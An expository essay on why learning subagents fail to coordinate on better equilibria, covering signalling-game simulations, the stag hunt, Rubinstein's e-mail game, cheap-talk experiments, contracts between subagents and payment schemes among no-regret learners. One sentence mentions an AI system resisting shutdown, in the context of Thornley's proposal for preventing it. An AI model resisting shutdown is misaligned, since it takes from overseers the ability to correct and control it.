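With two equally likely states and two signals, this rule reaches a perfect code with probability one. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved this in 2009, according to *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011). Simon Huttegger had already proved a similar result for populations that follow replicator dynamics.

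With more states, both kinds of learning can fail. Barrett ran 1,000 simulations of a million plays each, with as many signals as states.

| States | Runs without a perfect code | Success rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6 percent | about 2/3 |
| 4 | 21.9 percent | about 3/4 |
| 8 | 59.4 percent | mostly between 3/4 and 7/8 |

The failed runs end in partial pooling, where one signal stands for several states. In one of Barrett's three-state runs, the sender used signal 1 for both B and C, and the receiver responded to it with act B about 62 percent of the time and act C otherwise. Signals 0 and 2 both meant A. The players succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

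The players had a spare signal, but neither could put it to use alone. If the sender used signal 2 for C, the receiver would take it to mean A. If the receiver took signal 2 to mean C, it would be wrong whenever the sender used it for A. The situation resembles (B, B), but this equilibrium is easier to leave because it isn't strict. The sender could stop using signal 2 for A, the receiver could then take it to mean C, and the sender could finally use it for C and gain. The first two steps wouldn't change anyone's payoff, so reinforcement gives the players no reason to take them.

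Giving the learners more plays barely reduces the failure rate. In the four-state game, 23.2 percent of runs had failed after 100,000 plays, 21.9 percent after a million, and 19 percent after 100 million, although Barrett could run only 100 simulations of that last length.

Hu and colleagues proved that these failures can persist however long the players learn. Under the urn rule, the chance of success rises on average and converges, but its limit can be below 1. They draw a code as a network, with a line between each state and every signal that the players keep using for it. Any network has a positive probability of being the final code if every state and signal has a line and each connected piece contains only one state or only one signal.

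This condition explains why imperfect codes first appear at three states. With two states and two signals, only the perfect codes qualify, because if both states share a signal, the other signal stands for nothing. With three of each, one state can take two signals while the other two share the third, as in Barrett's run. There are nine such codes and only six perfect ones, so it is perhaps surprising that nine runs in ten succeed. With four states, the condition also permits codes that work only half the time. Barrett found it curious that he never saw one, but Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that they can occur but are rare.

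Learners fail more often when the states are not equally likely. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) notes that the two-state proof requires equally likely states. In Barrett's three-state game, 58 of 100 runs failed when one state occurred half the time and the others a quarter each. When one state occurred 80 percent of the time, none of the 100 runs produced a perfect code, and 37 did no better than a receiver who always guesses the common state.

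Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* how this can happen in a population that faces only two possible states. If everyone ignores the signals and acts on the more common state, they are right more than half the time. A few newcomers who respond to signals are right only half the time in this population, so they die out. If the states were equally likely, the newcomers would do as well as everyone else and could survive until enough senders began to use the signals.

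Partial pooling became much rarer in Barrett's simulations when the players had one more signal than there were states. In batches of 200 runs, the failure rate fell from 12 percent to 1.5 percent with three states, and from 18.5 percent to 3 percent with four. The extra signal has a good chance of becoming linked to a state that lacks a signal of its own.

The other change was to remove a ball of the drawn kind after each failure, as long as at least one remained. This lets the players forget a bad convention. When they added one ball for a success and removed one for a failure, 99.2 percent of four-state runs succeeded, up from 78.1 percent. With eight states, the same setting lowered the share of runs that reached the top band of success from 40.6 percent without punishment to 18.5 percent. Adding two balls for a success and removing one for a failure raised that share to 88.8 percent.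 The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on the size of the game. However, Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that a different reinforcement rule, which breaks each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions, reaches an optimal code for any number of states.

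## Why recognising a better outcome is not enough

Barrett's signallers learned only whether each attempt had worked, which could explain their imperfect codes. The two subagents in the stag hunt, by contrast, can read the whole payoff table, and both rank (A, A) first. They can still stay at (B, B), because each can see that (A, A) is better without expecting the other to play A.

### Ranking, knowing and expecting

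To say that the subagents "recognise" the better outcome could mean any of four things.

1. Each subagent ranks (A, A) above (B, B).
2. Each knows that the other ranks them that way.
3. The ranking is common knowledge. Each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that too, and so on without end.
4. Each expects the other to play A with a probability above 2/3.

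Only the last of these changes a best reply, because A's advantage over B is 3p − 2, where p is the probability that the partner plays A.

Suppose the ranking is common knowledge but each subagent puts p at 10 percent. Row plays B because it expects Column to play B, and it can explain Column's choice by supposing that Column expects B from Row. Row can repeat this reasoning at every further level without contradicting anything it knows about Column's preferences. Knowing that a partner is rational and has these payoffs rules out only the actions that no expectation could justify. In the stag hunt, some expectations justify A and others justify B, so neither action is ruled out.

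A subagent can also form the right expectation about its partner without knowing the partner's payoffs. If it has seen the partner play A in nine rounds out of ten, it has good reason to play A, whatever those payoffs are.

### The electronic mail game

Common knowledge is hard to achieve when players can communicate only through an unreliable channel. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long exchange of messages and confirmations may not help them at all.

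The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the argument with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose to stay or go. Conditions have a 51 percent chance of being ordinary, in which case each player gets 2 if both stay. Otherwise conditions are good, and each player gets 2 if both go, while anyone who stays gets 0. A player who goes alone loses 4 under either condition. Only Lizzi can see the conditions.

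1. If conditions are good, Lizzi's computer automatically sends Joanna an e-mail. If they are ordinary, it sends nothing.
2. A computer that receives an e-mail automatically sends one back to confirm it.
3. Each e-mail goes missing with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss.
4. Each player sees how many e-mails her own computer has sent, and then makes her choice.

If ε is 1 percent, the exchange under good conditions averages 100 e-mails. Neither player goes, even though by the end both know that conditions are good, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels.

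Start with Lizzi when her computer has sent nothing. She knows that conditions are ordinary, so she stays.

If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are ordinary or they are good and the first e-mail went missing. The weights on these two explanations are 0.51 and 0.49 × 0.01. Joanna is therefore about 99 percent sure that conditions are ordinary and that Lizzi will stay, so she stays too.

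Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one e-mail and received no confirmation. She knows that conditions are good, but either her e-mail went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own e-mail went missing is therefore

z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is slightly more than one half. In that case Joanna has sent nothing and will stay. Even if Joanna would certainly go otherwise, Lizzi can expect at most

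−4z + 2(1 − z) = 2 − 6z

from going. That is about −1, and staying gives her 0, so she stays.

Joanna faces the same calculation when her computer has sent one e-mail, because it is slightly more likely than not that her confirmation went missing and Lizzi is in the position just described. The same reasoning applies to Lizzi with two e-mails, then to Joanna with two, and so on for any number. Each player averages 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, but both could have had 2 every time if the conditions had been common knowledge.

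The result depends on the size of the loss from going alone. If the loss is 4, going is worthwhile only if the other player goes with a probability above 2/3, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. The sender of an unanswered e-mail is never more than about half sure that the other player will go. If the loss were 1, the threshold would be 1/3, and Lizzi could go whenever she had sent an e-mail and Joanna whenever she had received one.

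Coordination also depends on how the messages travel. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. But in *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the risky action if messages rarely fail. Suppose that under good conditions the mediator sends each player one e-mail, and each e-mail has an independent 1 percent chance of getting lost. A player who receives one is 99 percent sure the other did too. If both go whenever they receive an e-mail, going earns 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94 on average. There is no common knowledge, because neither player can be certain that the other knows the conditions, but each is confident enough about what the other will do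 to take the risk.

### Small steps taken together

Two subagents that want to leave (B, B) might try to do it gradually, with each playing A a little more often. Suppose both play A with probability p, independently of each other. They both play A with probability p², and each is the lone A-player or the lone B-player with probability p(1 − p). Each subagent's average payoff is

4p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 3p² − p + 2.

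The average payoff falls at first as p rises, reaches its lowest value at p = 1/6, and returns to 2 only at p = 1/3. When p is small, nearly every departure from (B, B) is a mismatch, which gives the two subagents an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 2.

A shared random signal removes the mismatches. If the biased coin described earlier picks (A, A) with probability p and (B, B) otherwise, each subagent earns 2 + 2p on average.

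| Chance that each plays A | Payoff if independent | Payoff with a shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 percent | 1.99 | 2.02 |
| 1/6 | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

An Alignment Forum post describes agents that look for Pareto improvements only among small changes to their present behaviour. In its stag hunt example, two such agents can settle on hunting hare because no small increase in stag hunting by one or both of them helps. If they share a source of randomness, they can move towards any outcome on the Pareto frontier.

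An agent could also accept losses on the way to the better outcome, but according to the post, this leaves it vulnerable if its partner never changes strategy. In the running example, a subagent that raises its chance of playing A to the 2/3 threshold earns only 2/3 per round if its partner keeps playing B.

Even when moving toward A together would raise both subagents' payoffs, each has an incentive to leave the move to the other. If both play A with probability p = 1/2, each averages 2.25, which is better than the 2 they get at (B, B), but either could get 2.5 by going back to B while the other stays at 1/2. That incentive lasts until p passes 2/3. The initial drop in average payoff as p rises from zero is also much worse in a larger group. In the ten-subagent version, the average falls to about 0.72 and does not return to 2 until each subagent plays A about 92 percent of the time.

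### Fifteen people with the table in front of them

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested something very close to this with people. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each round, without talking. Each player's payoff in dollars was

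0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose effort level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 got $0.10. Effort above the group's minimum cost a player money and achieved nothing, while a player who dropped below everyone else saved 10 cents per level but lost 20. It was therefore a strict equilibrium for everyone to choose the same level, whichever of the seven it was, and everyone preferred the equilibrium at 7.

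The experimenters announced the payoffs publicly before play began, so the ranking of the equilibria was nearly common knowledge. After each round, they normally announced only the lowest effort. Choices varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. The same people then played with the cost of effort set to zero, then with the cost restored, and finally some played in pairs.

| Group | Cost of effort | Outcome |
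|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people | 10 cents per level | 72 percent at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Same people | none | 96 percent at the highest effort by round 5 |
| Same people | 10 cents per level | 84 percent at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs | 10 cents per level | 90 percent at the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Changing pairs | 10 cents per level | no clear trend |

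The players probably understood the game, since nearly everyone chose high effort in the round where effort was free and carried no risk. Crawford attributes the collapse to the players' uncertainty about one another. To choose 7, a person has to believe that its merits are so obvious that everyone else will probably think them obvious to all.

As in the stag hunt with many subagents, this is harder in a larger group. If each of the others chooses either 7 or 1, 7 is the better choice only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, each of the other 14 must choose 7 with a probability of at least about 95 percent.

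Group size isn't the whole explanation, though, because the changing pairs were the same size as the fixed ones. A player with a fixed partner can choose a high effort now, hoping to influence the partner later, much as a patient subagent can teach a fictitious player to play A. The fixed pairs managed this even though they had just taken part in a group that had collapsed.

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) list several replications of the collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, in and outside the laboratory. Groups did better when the best equilibrium paid more, when effort cost less, or when they played more rounds. In one experiment with 101 effort levels and twice as many rounds, choices tended to rise slowly. These findings are good reasons not to treat the 1990 result as typical of human coordination.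 The result is still useful here because everyone prefers the best equilibrium in all these versions, and whether people reach it depends on risk, cost and experience.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) found that selling the right to play also changes expectations. Someone who buys a place presumably expects to earn at least the price. The other players can see the price too, so they can rule out the equilibria that pay less.

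### Promises that cost nothing

Letting the players talk does not remove any equilibrium if the talk is what economists call cheap, meaning that it does not reduce the speaker's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Everyone may still ignore the messages, and then nobody has a reason to send meaningful ones. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) find it absurd that people who share a language would ignore each other this way, since people start from the usual meaning of a remark and then ask whether it is credible. Subagents without a shared language would first have to solve a signalling game.

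Farrell and Rabin use two tests of credibility for a remark like "I will play A". It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the stag hunt the remark passes the first test, because a speaker whose partner plays A gets 4 from A and 3 from B. It fails the second, because a speaker who means to play B also wants the partner to play A, which raises the speaker's payoff from 2 to 3.

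Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that agreeing to play a better equilibrium may not give players any more reason to play it. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even a player who intends to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag, because that pays 8 rather than 7. Every player would therefore promise to hunt stag, whatever they intended to do, so the promise tells the listener only that the speaker wants them to hunt stag, which they already knew.

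Joseph Farrell had argued in 1988 that the strength of Aumann's criticism depends on whether players choose their action before or after they send their message. He found the criticism compelling when they choose first. He thought the matter much less clear when they speak first, because someone who expects to be believed then has a reason to do as they said. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate considerably.

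The experiments partly support both sides. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a stag hunt in which the safe action always paid 800, the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it, and a lone risk-taker got nothing. Without messages, pairs never reached the efficient outcome. They reached it in 53 percent of cases when one player could send a message and in 90 percent when both could. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to this game, because a player who means to choose the safe action gains nothing by lying.

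Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared that game with one in which a player who chooses the safe action earns 900 if the partner takes the risk and only 700 if not. They had 160 people at the University of Manchester play ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do.

| | 800 game | 700/900 game |
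|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome without talk | 2 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Efficient outcome with talk | 70 percent | 18.5 percent |
| Players who kept a promise to take the risk | 87 percent | 45 percent |

In the 700/900 game, talk even increased the share of mismatched pairs from 27 to 47 percent. This strongly supports Aumann, but the change in payoffs also raises how confident a player must be before taking the risk, from 4/5 to 7/8, so the incentive to lie may not account for the whole difference.

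*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports very different results from those in Manchester. It tested three stag hunts in Barcelona, and Aumann's argument applies to all three. One player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper for the other to see, and then both chose. When the slip promised the risky action, senders and receivers each took it 94 percent of the time. Without messages, only 35 percent of choices were risky. The thresholds in the three games were 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8, but the results hardly differed between them, so a high threshold can't explain why communication was so much less effective in Manchester.

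Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When everyone knew that the speaker had to choose an action before writing the message, listeners took the risk after only 52 percent of promises, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from play without messages. The payoffs and the words were the same as before, but listeners had less reason to expect the speaker's action to match the promise. Written promises also did not persuade people to act against their own payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same procedure, speakers promised to cooperate 80 percent of the time, but 90 percent of all choices were defections.

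### Asking what we should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a more radical remedy, team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" It finds the joint action that is best for the group and plays its own part in it. In the stag hunt the best joint action is (A, A), so two team reasoners both play A.

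Bacharach's theory also allows for doubt about whether the others reason as a team. Suppose each subagent is a team reasoner with probability w, independently of the other, and plays B if it isn't. If team reasoners play A, the average payoff is 3w² − w + 2, the same formula as for small joint steps. This is better than the payoff from (B, B) when w is above 1/3, whereas a subagent that considers only its own payoff must be more than 2/3 sure that its partner will play A before it does better by playing A itself.

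Between those two thresholds, team reasoning requires a sacrifice. At w = 1/2, a team reasoner expects 2 for itself from A and would expect 2.5 from B, but it plays A because the plan raises the pair's average from 2 to 2.25. Critics object that the theory here presupposes the unity it was meant to explain. A subagent that gives up half a point for the pair no longer chooses by its own payoff, so the modeller might as well have described the pair as a single chooser from the start. Above w = 2/3, team reasoning requires no sacrifice, but A is already the ordinary best reply there.

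A defender can fairly answer that people often think as members of a family or a sports team, and that a designer could build subagents to do the same. But the unity then comes from upbringing or design, not from the subagents' agreement about which outcome is better. Fictitious play and exponential weights would not produce it either, since both rules compare only a subagent's own actions.

Harsanyi and Selten faced the same difficulty when they gave payoff dominance priority in their theory of equilibrium selection. They wrote, in a passage that Clark and colleagues quote, that one can't expect players to act on payoff dominance unless it is part of their concept of rationality "from the very beginning", and that free communication may not be enough. Charness notes that by 1993 Aumann's arguments had convinced Harsanyi to compare equilibria by risk dominance alone.

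## Contracts between subagents

A promise to play A isn't binding, so the listener still has to guess what the speaker will do. An enforceable contract removes the need to guess. Suppose the two subagents in the stag hunt can sign a contract that fines either of them 2.5 for playing B. Once both sign, B yields 0.5 against A and −0.5 against B, while A still yields 4 and 0, so A is better whatever the partner does. Both play A, neither is fined, and each earns 4. Signing isn't risky, because the contract takes effect only if both sign.

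If escape takes so little, we might expect capable subagents to find it. That claim has been central to a debate about whether a group of agents ends up behaving like a single agent.

### A committee that nobody can drain

The debate grew out of coherence arguments, which hold that a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. The usual illustration is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. That person will pay a little for each swap to an option they prefer, so after three swaps they have their original option and less money. This can happen even if they know from the start which offers they will get.

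John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that a system can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. One example is a committee in which every member can veto a swap. Each swap that passes makes every member better off, so no series of swaps can lead back to the start. But the committee may refuse to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy and also refuse the reverse trade. This isn't indifference, because the committee may still refuse after a small improvement to the pizza it is offered.

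Wentworth gave up part of this view after an argument with Nate Soares, who wrote it up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The argument concerns the difference between losing resources and passing up a guaranteed gain. Alice and Bob form a small market that receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Accepting both would have left Alice two peppers ahead and Bob where he started, and Alice could then have given Bob one of the peppers. Soares expects sufficiently competent traders to find such deals, since they value the peppers.

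The subagents may not even need to trade with each other. Suppose the market is equally likely to receive an offer where Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or one where Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If Alice and Bob agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and David Lorell developed the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, John and David share a pizza. They receive three offers to swap it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they swap only if both prefer the new one.

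| Utility | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **John** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **David** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either topping. A single utility function can't describe the pair by giving equal scores to toppings they won't swap in either direction. Mushroom would have to score the same as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

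John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Each concession hurts the person who makes it, but the two concessions together shift the pair from mushroom towards pepperoni. However, David gives up more than he gets if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy.

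Wentworth and Lorell fix this by randomising. When the two sign, John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. The probabilities are chosen so that the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same as without a contract.

The essay doesn't specify how likely each offer is, so suppose the pair start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. In that case John should always give up his veto, and David should give up his with probability 2/3.

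| | No contract | Both vetoes gone | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ends with mushroom** | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| **Ends with pepperoni** | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| **Ends with anchovy** | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
| **Ends with sausage** | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |
| **David's average utility** | 3.234 | 3.250 | 3.281 |
| **John's average utility** | 3.234 | 3.344 | 3.281 |

The randomised contract moves 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves everything else alone, so each of them gains 3/64.

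The same method applies whenever a group prefers one state to another but has no preference between either of them and some third state. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps in the group's preferences are unstable, because the members can always gain by contracting to fill them. Once no gaps remain, a single utility function describes the group's choices. Their argument is informal, and they hope someone else will make it rigorous.

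The stag hunt is simpler than the pizza example because agreement doesn't require randomisation. A committee at (B, B) would unanimously accept a proposal to move straight to (A, A). But two learners never receive such a proposal. Each controls only its own action, and the first to move gets 0.

### What the contract takes for granted

The argument needs four premises.

1. The members foresee the gain from a contract.
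2. They have the same beliefs about which opportunities are coming.
3. They can bind themselves to do things they will later want to refuse.
4. They can agree on one contract out of the many that would help.

Wentworth and Lorell discuss weaknesses in all but the third. They call the first problem inconsistent myopia. John and David judge each swap only by the pizza it gives them, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of later swaps. This would make sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, had set their preferences in advance. Alternatively, John and David could look ahead during trading too. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza would be worth having even if neither of them wanted to eat it. But its value would fall as time ran out or as they learned there were fewer vegetarians than they thought, so the contract would have to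 be a plan that adapts to the time left and to what they learn.

As for the second premise, David may expect many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni while John expects many chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. Each then expects to lose a lot from his own concession, and there may be no probabilities that both would accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible, but don't show how.

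The fourth premise can fail even in the small example above. Both contracts in the table are better for both people than no contract, but John prefers the one that removes both vetoes and David prefers the randomised one. Soares concedes that utility functions alone can't settle such a dispute, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. The members also need some shared idea of what is fair.

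### Avoiding the loss without a single utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that John and David do badly but blames their decision rule. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he had already argued that no theorem shows what coherence arguments claim. He has a practical interest in this because he has proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown.

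Suppose the pair have mushroom and know that they can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule blocks the first trade. Thornley proposes that they instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another available one would be at least as good for every member and better for at least one. John and David would then reject keeping the mushroom, because two trades would get them pepperoni. They would avoid the loss without having to form a preference between anchovy and pepperoni, and could still choose arbitrarily between those two.

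Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades will be available later. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain later offer as a lottery and apply the same rule to lotteries. If they don't know that a better option existed, they do miss out, but they also have no reason to change their preferences.

Sami Petersen turned this reply into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent discard the dominated plans among those still open to it. It then avoids any remaining plan that another remaining plan strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead with this rule is opportunistic, even under uncertainty and with gaps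 in its preferences. An agent that looks only one step ahead is unexploitable under certainty but may still miss gains.

Such an agent might still fill the gaps in its preferences gradually as it makes more choices. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when it knows what choices it may face. If unforeseen options appear, some gaps can close in practice, but he proves a limit on how far this can go. He leaves out cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events. Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps close at once. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Wentworth's objection still matters to anyone who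 deals with the agent after it has picked a plan.

This disagreement doesn't matter for the stag hunt. Both sides agree that a collection that compares joint plans will leave (B, B), and they disagree only about whether it must then have a single utility function. Petersen's rule also changes nothing for the subagents separately, because each already has a complete ranking of the outcomes. If a subagent expects its partner to play B, its best plan is still to play B.

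### Adding a signature

Two of the four premises hold for learners at (B, B) that use fictitious play or no-regret algorithms. Their beliefs agree, since each expects the other to play B. They have nothing to bargain over, because (A, A) is the best outcome for both.

The other two premises fail. Fictitious play and exponential weights compare only a learner's own actions, so neither calculates the value of learners changing their actions together. A learner also cannot bind itself under either rule, because it makes a new choice every round and the payoff table contains no action that commits it to anything.

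A designer could add a contract by giving each subagent a third action, "sign". If both sign, the system makes both play A, and if only one signs, the system makes that one play B. One subagent's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Sign** | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Signing is never worse than B, and it is better if the other subagent signs too. If the fictitious players who start with weights of 1 on A and 9 on B also put a weight of 1 on signing, the scores are 4 for A, 23 for B and 25 for signing, so both sign in the first round and earn 4 from then on. A thousand earlier rounds of B wouldn't prevent this, because they add 2,000 to the scores of both B and signing. Without the contract, a partner would need to play A for about 2,000 rounds after such a history before the other switched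 to A. But if the starting weight on signing is zero, B and signing tie, and players who break ties by keeping their current action never sign.

Exponential weights also learns to sign if it starts with equal weights on the three actions. So these learners can use a contract without becoming more far-sighted, provided someone else has devised it, added it to the game and arranged to enforce it. Larger groups learn more slowly. If each of ten subagents signs with probability 1/3 and the contract requires all ten, the other nine all sign in only about one round in 19,683, so at first a learner sees almost no benefit from signing.

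### Poor but not exploitable

Without a contract, a collection stuck at (B, B) passes up a guaranteed gain of 2 per subagent in every round, so in Petersen's terms it is not opportunistic. But no series of deals with an outsider could leave either subagent with less than 2 if every deal requires both subagents' consent, because each would accept only deals that raise its payoff.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that a third party could still profit from the collection by arranging the missing contract and taking a share of the gains. A broker who could enforce (A, A) might charge each subagent 1.9 per round, collecting 3.8 in total and leaving each subagent with 2.1 instead of 2. The fee is steep, but it isn't a money pump, since both subagents end up better off.

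Calling the collection incoherent can also mislead, because its behaviour at (B, B) fits a utility function. An observer who saw only the collection's actions could take it for a single agent maximising the shared payoff of the earlier game with the same best replies, where (B, B) is the best outcome. But neither subagent has this utility function, and both prefer the other equilibrium to (B, B).

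Soares grants that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. In his dialogue, Wentworth's side says that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading energy, however good the argument for doing so. Soares replies that he was describing much more capable agents. On that reading, his argument gives no reason to expect two copies of exponential weights to leave (B, B).

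### Learners that pay each other

*Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies a kind of contract that works with ordinary no-regret learners. Each learner plays on behalf of a user. Before play starts, each user chooses a payment policy, which specifies how much their learner will pay the others after each combination of actions. The learners then play repeatedly and treat the payments as part of their payoffs. They never reason about the policies themselves, so the users must anticipate how the policies will affect play. The system enforces the payments.

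Their first example is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. Without payments, both learners defect and get 1/3 each. If only the second cooperates, the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing. If the first user's learner offers to pay the second slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the second does better by cooperating, and the first continues to defect. The first then gets a little under 5/3 and the second a little over 1/3, so both gain and their total payoff triples.

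For this to be an equilibrium between the users, the first user has to add another rule: their learner makes the largest allowed payment whenever it cooperates itself. This stops the second user from paying that learner to cooperate. In a mirror-image equilibrium, the second user pays the first, but the total is only 1.

Payments don't necessarily lead to mutual cooperation. For example, a symmetric prisoner's dilemma might give each player 1 for mutual defection and 2.5 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the equilibria that Kolumbus and colleagues find, one player pays the other to cooperate and then defects. The players' total payoff rises from 2 to 3, but mutual cooperation would have given them 5.

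Payments work better in a stag hunt. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium, at least one user gains by choosing payments that make it the only long-run outcome. The average cost per round shrinks to zero, because the learners make these payments only when they stray from that outcome. Suppose Row's learner promises that whenever it plays B, it will pay Column 3 if Column also plays B and 6 if Column plays A. The payoffs become:

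| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays B** | −3, 6 | −1, 5 |

A is now better for each learner whatever the other does, and at (A, A) nobody pays anything.

Row loses points during the transition. Suppose both learners use exponential weights with the same step size as before and have nearly settled at (B, B), with a 1 percent chance of playing A. Row loses about 61 points in total before both learn to play A, and makes up the loss by about round 70. This is roughly what a patient player does when it teaches a player using fictitious play to hunt stag, except that Row's user has to plan only once, when choosing the policy.

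In two-player games, every equilibrium between the users leaves both at least as well off as they were without payments, because either user can restore the original game by sending the other's payments back. This result covers only the users who choose the payments. Kolumbus and colleagues use auctions to show how the payments can affect everyone else.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The user who values the item most can have their learner pay each rival a small amount for bidding zero. This payment policy also makes it very expensive for that learner to bid anything but the item's true value to its user, so the rivals can't win at a profit. They learn to bid zero, and the winner pays the auctioneer nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this arrangement is an approximate equilibrium between the users.

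In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Suppose the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. If neither bidder pays the other, common no-regret learners bid the price up to about 0.5, which leaves the first bidder with a profit of 0.5 and the second with nothing. The first bidder's best simple policy is to pay the second 0.25 each time the second bids zero. The first bidder's average profit is then about 0.56 and the second's is 0.25, while the auctioneer's revenue falls by more than half. The bidders' behaviour in simulations of 100,000 auctions closely matched the theory.

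As Soares expects of competent traders, the bidders have found a deal that benefits them both, but it comes at the auctioneer's expense. Similarly, if two of three subagents in a collection pay each other for behaviour that hurts the third, the third may have no profitable way to stop them.

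## Learning rules that reach the best equilibrium

Contracts and payments move two learners out of (B, B) by changing the game. A designer can also keep the payoffs and change the learning rule. Fictitious play and exponential weights only compare a subagent's own actions with each other. To reach (A, A) reliably, a rule must also use something else, such as the size of a payoff, a message from the other subagents, or an assumption about what they will do.

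### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume brought into game theory in 1993, makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

1. In each round, one randomly chosen subagent may change its action, and the others repeat theirs.
2. That subagent works out what each of its actions would pay against the others' current actions.
3. It picks an action with payoff u with a probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where τ is a noise level above zero.

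In a game with a potential function φ, the long-run share of rounds the subagents spend at each joint action is proportional to e^(φ/τ). As τ falls towards zero, they spend nearly all their time where φ is highest.

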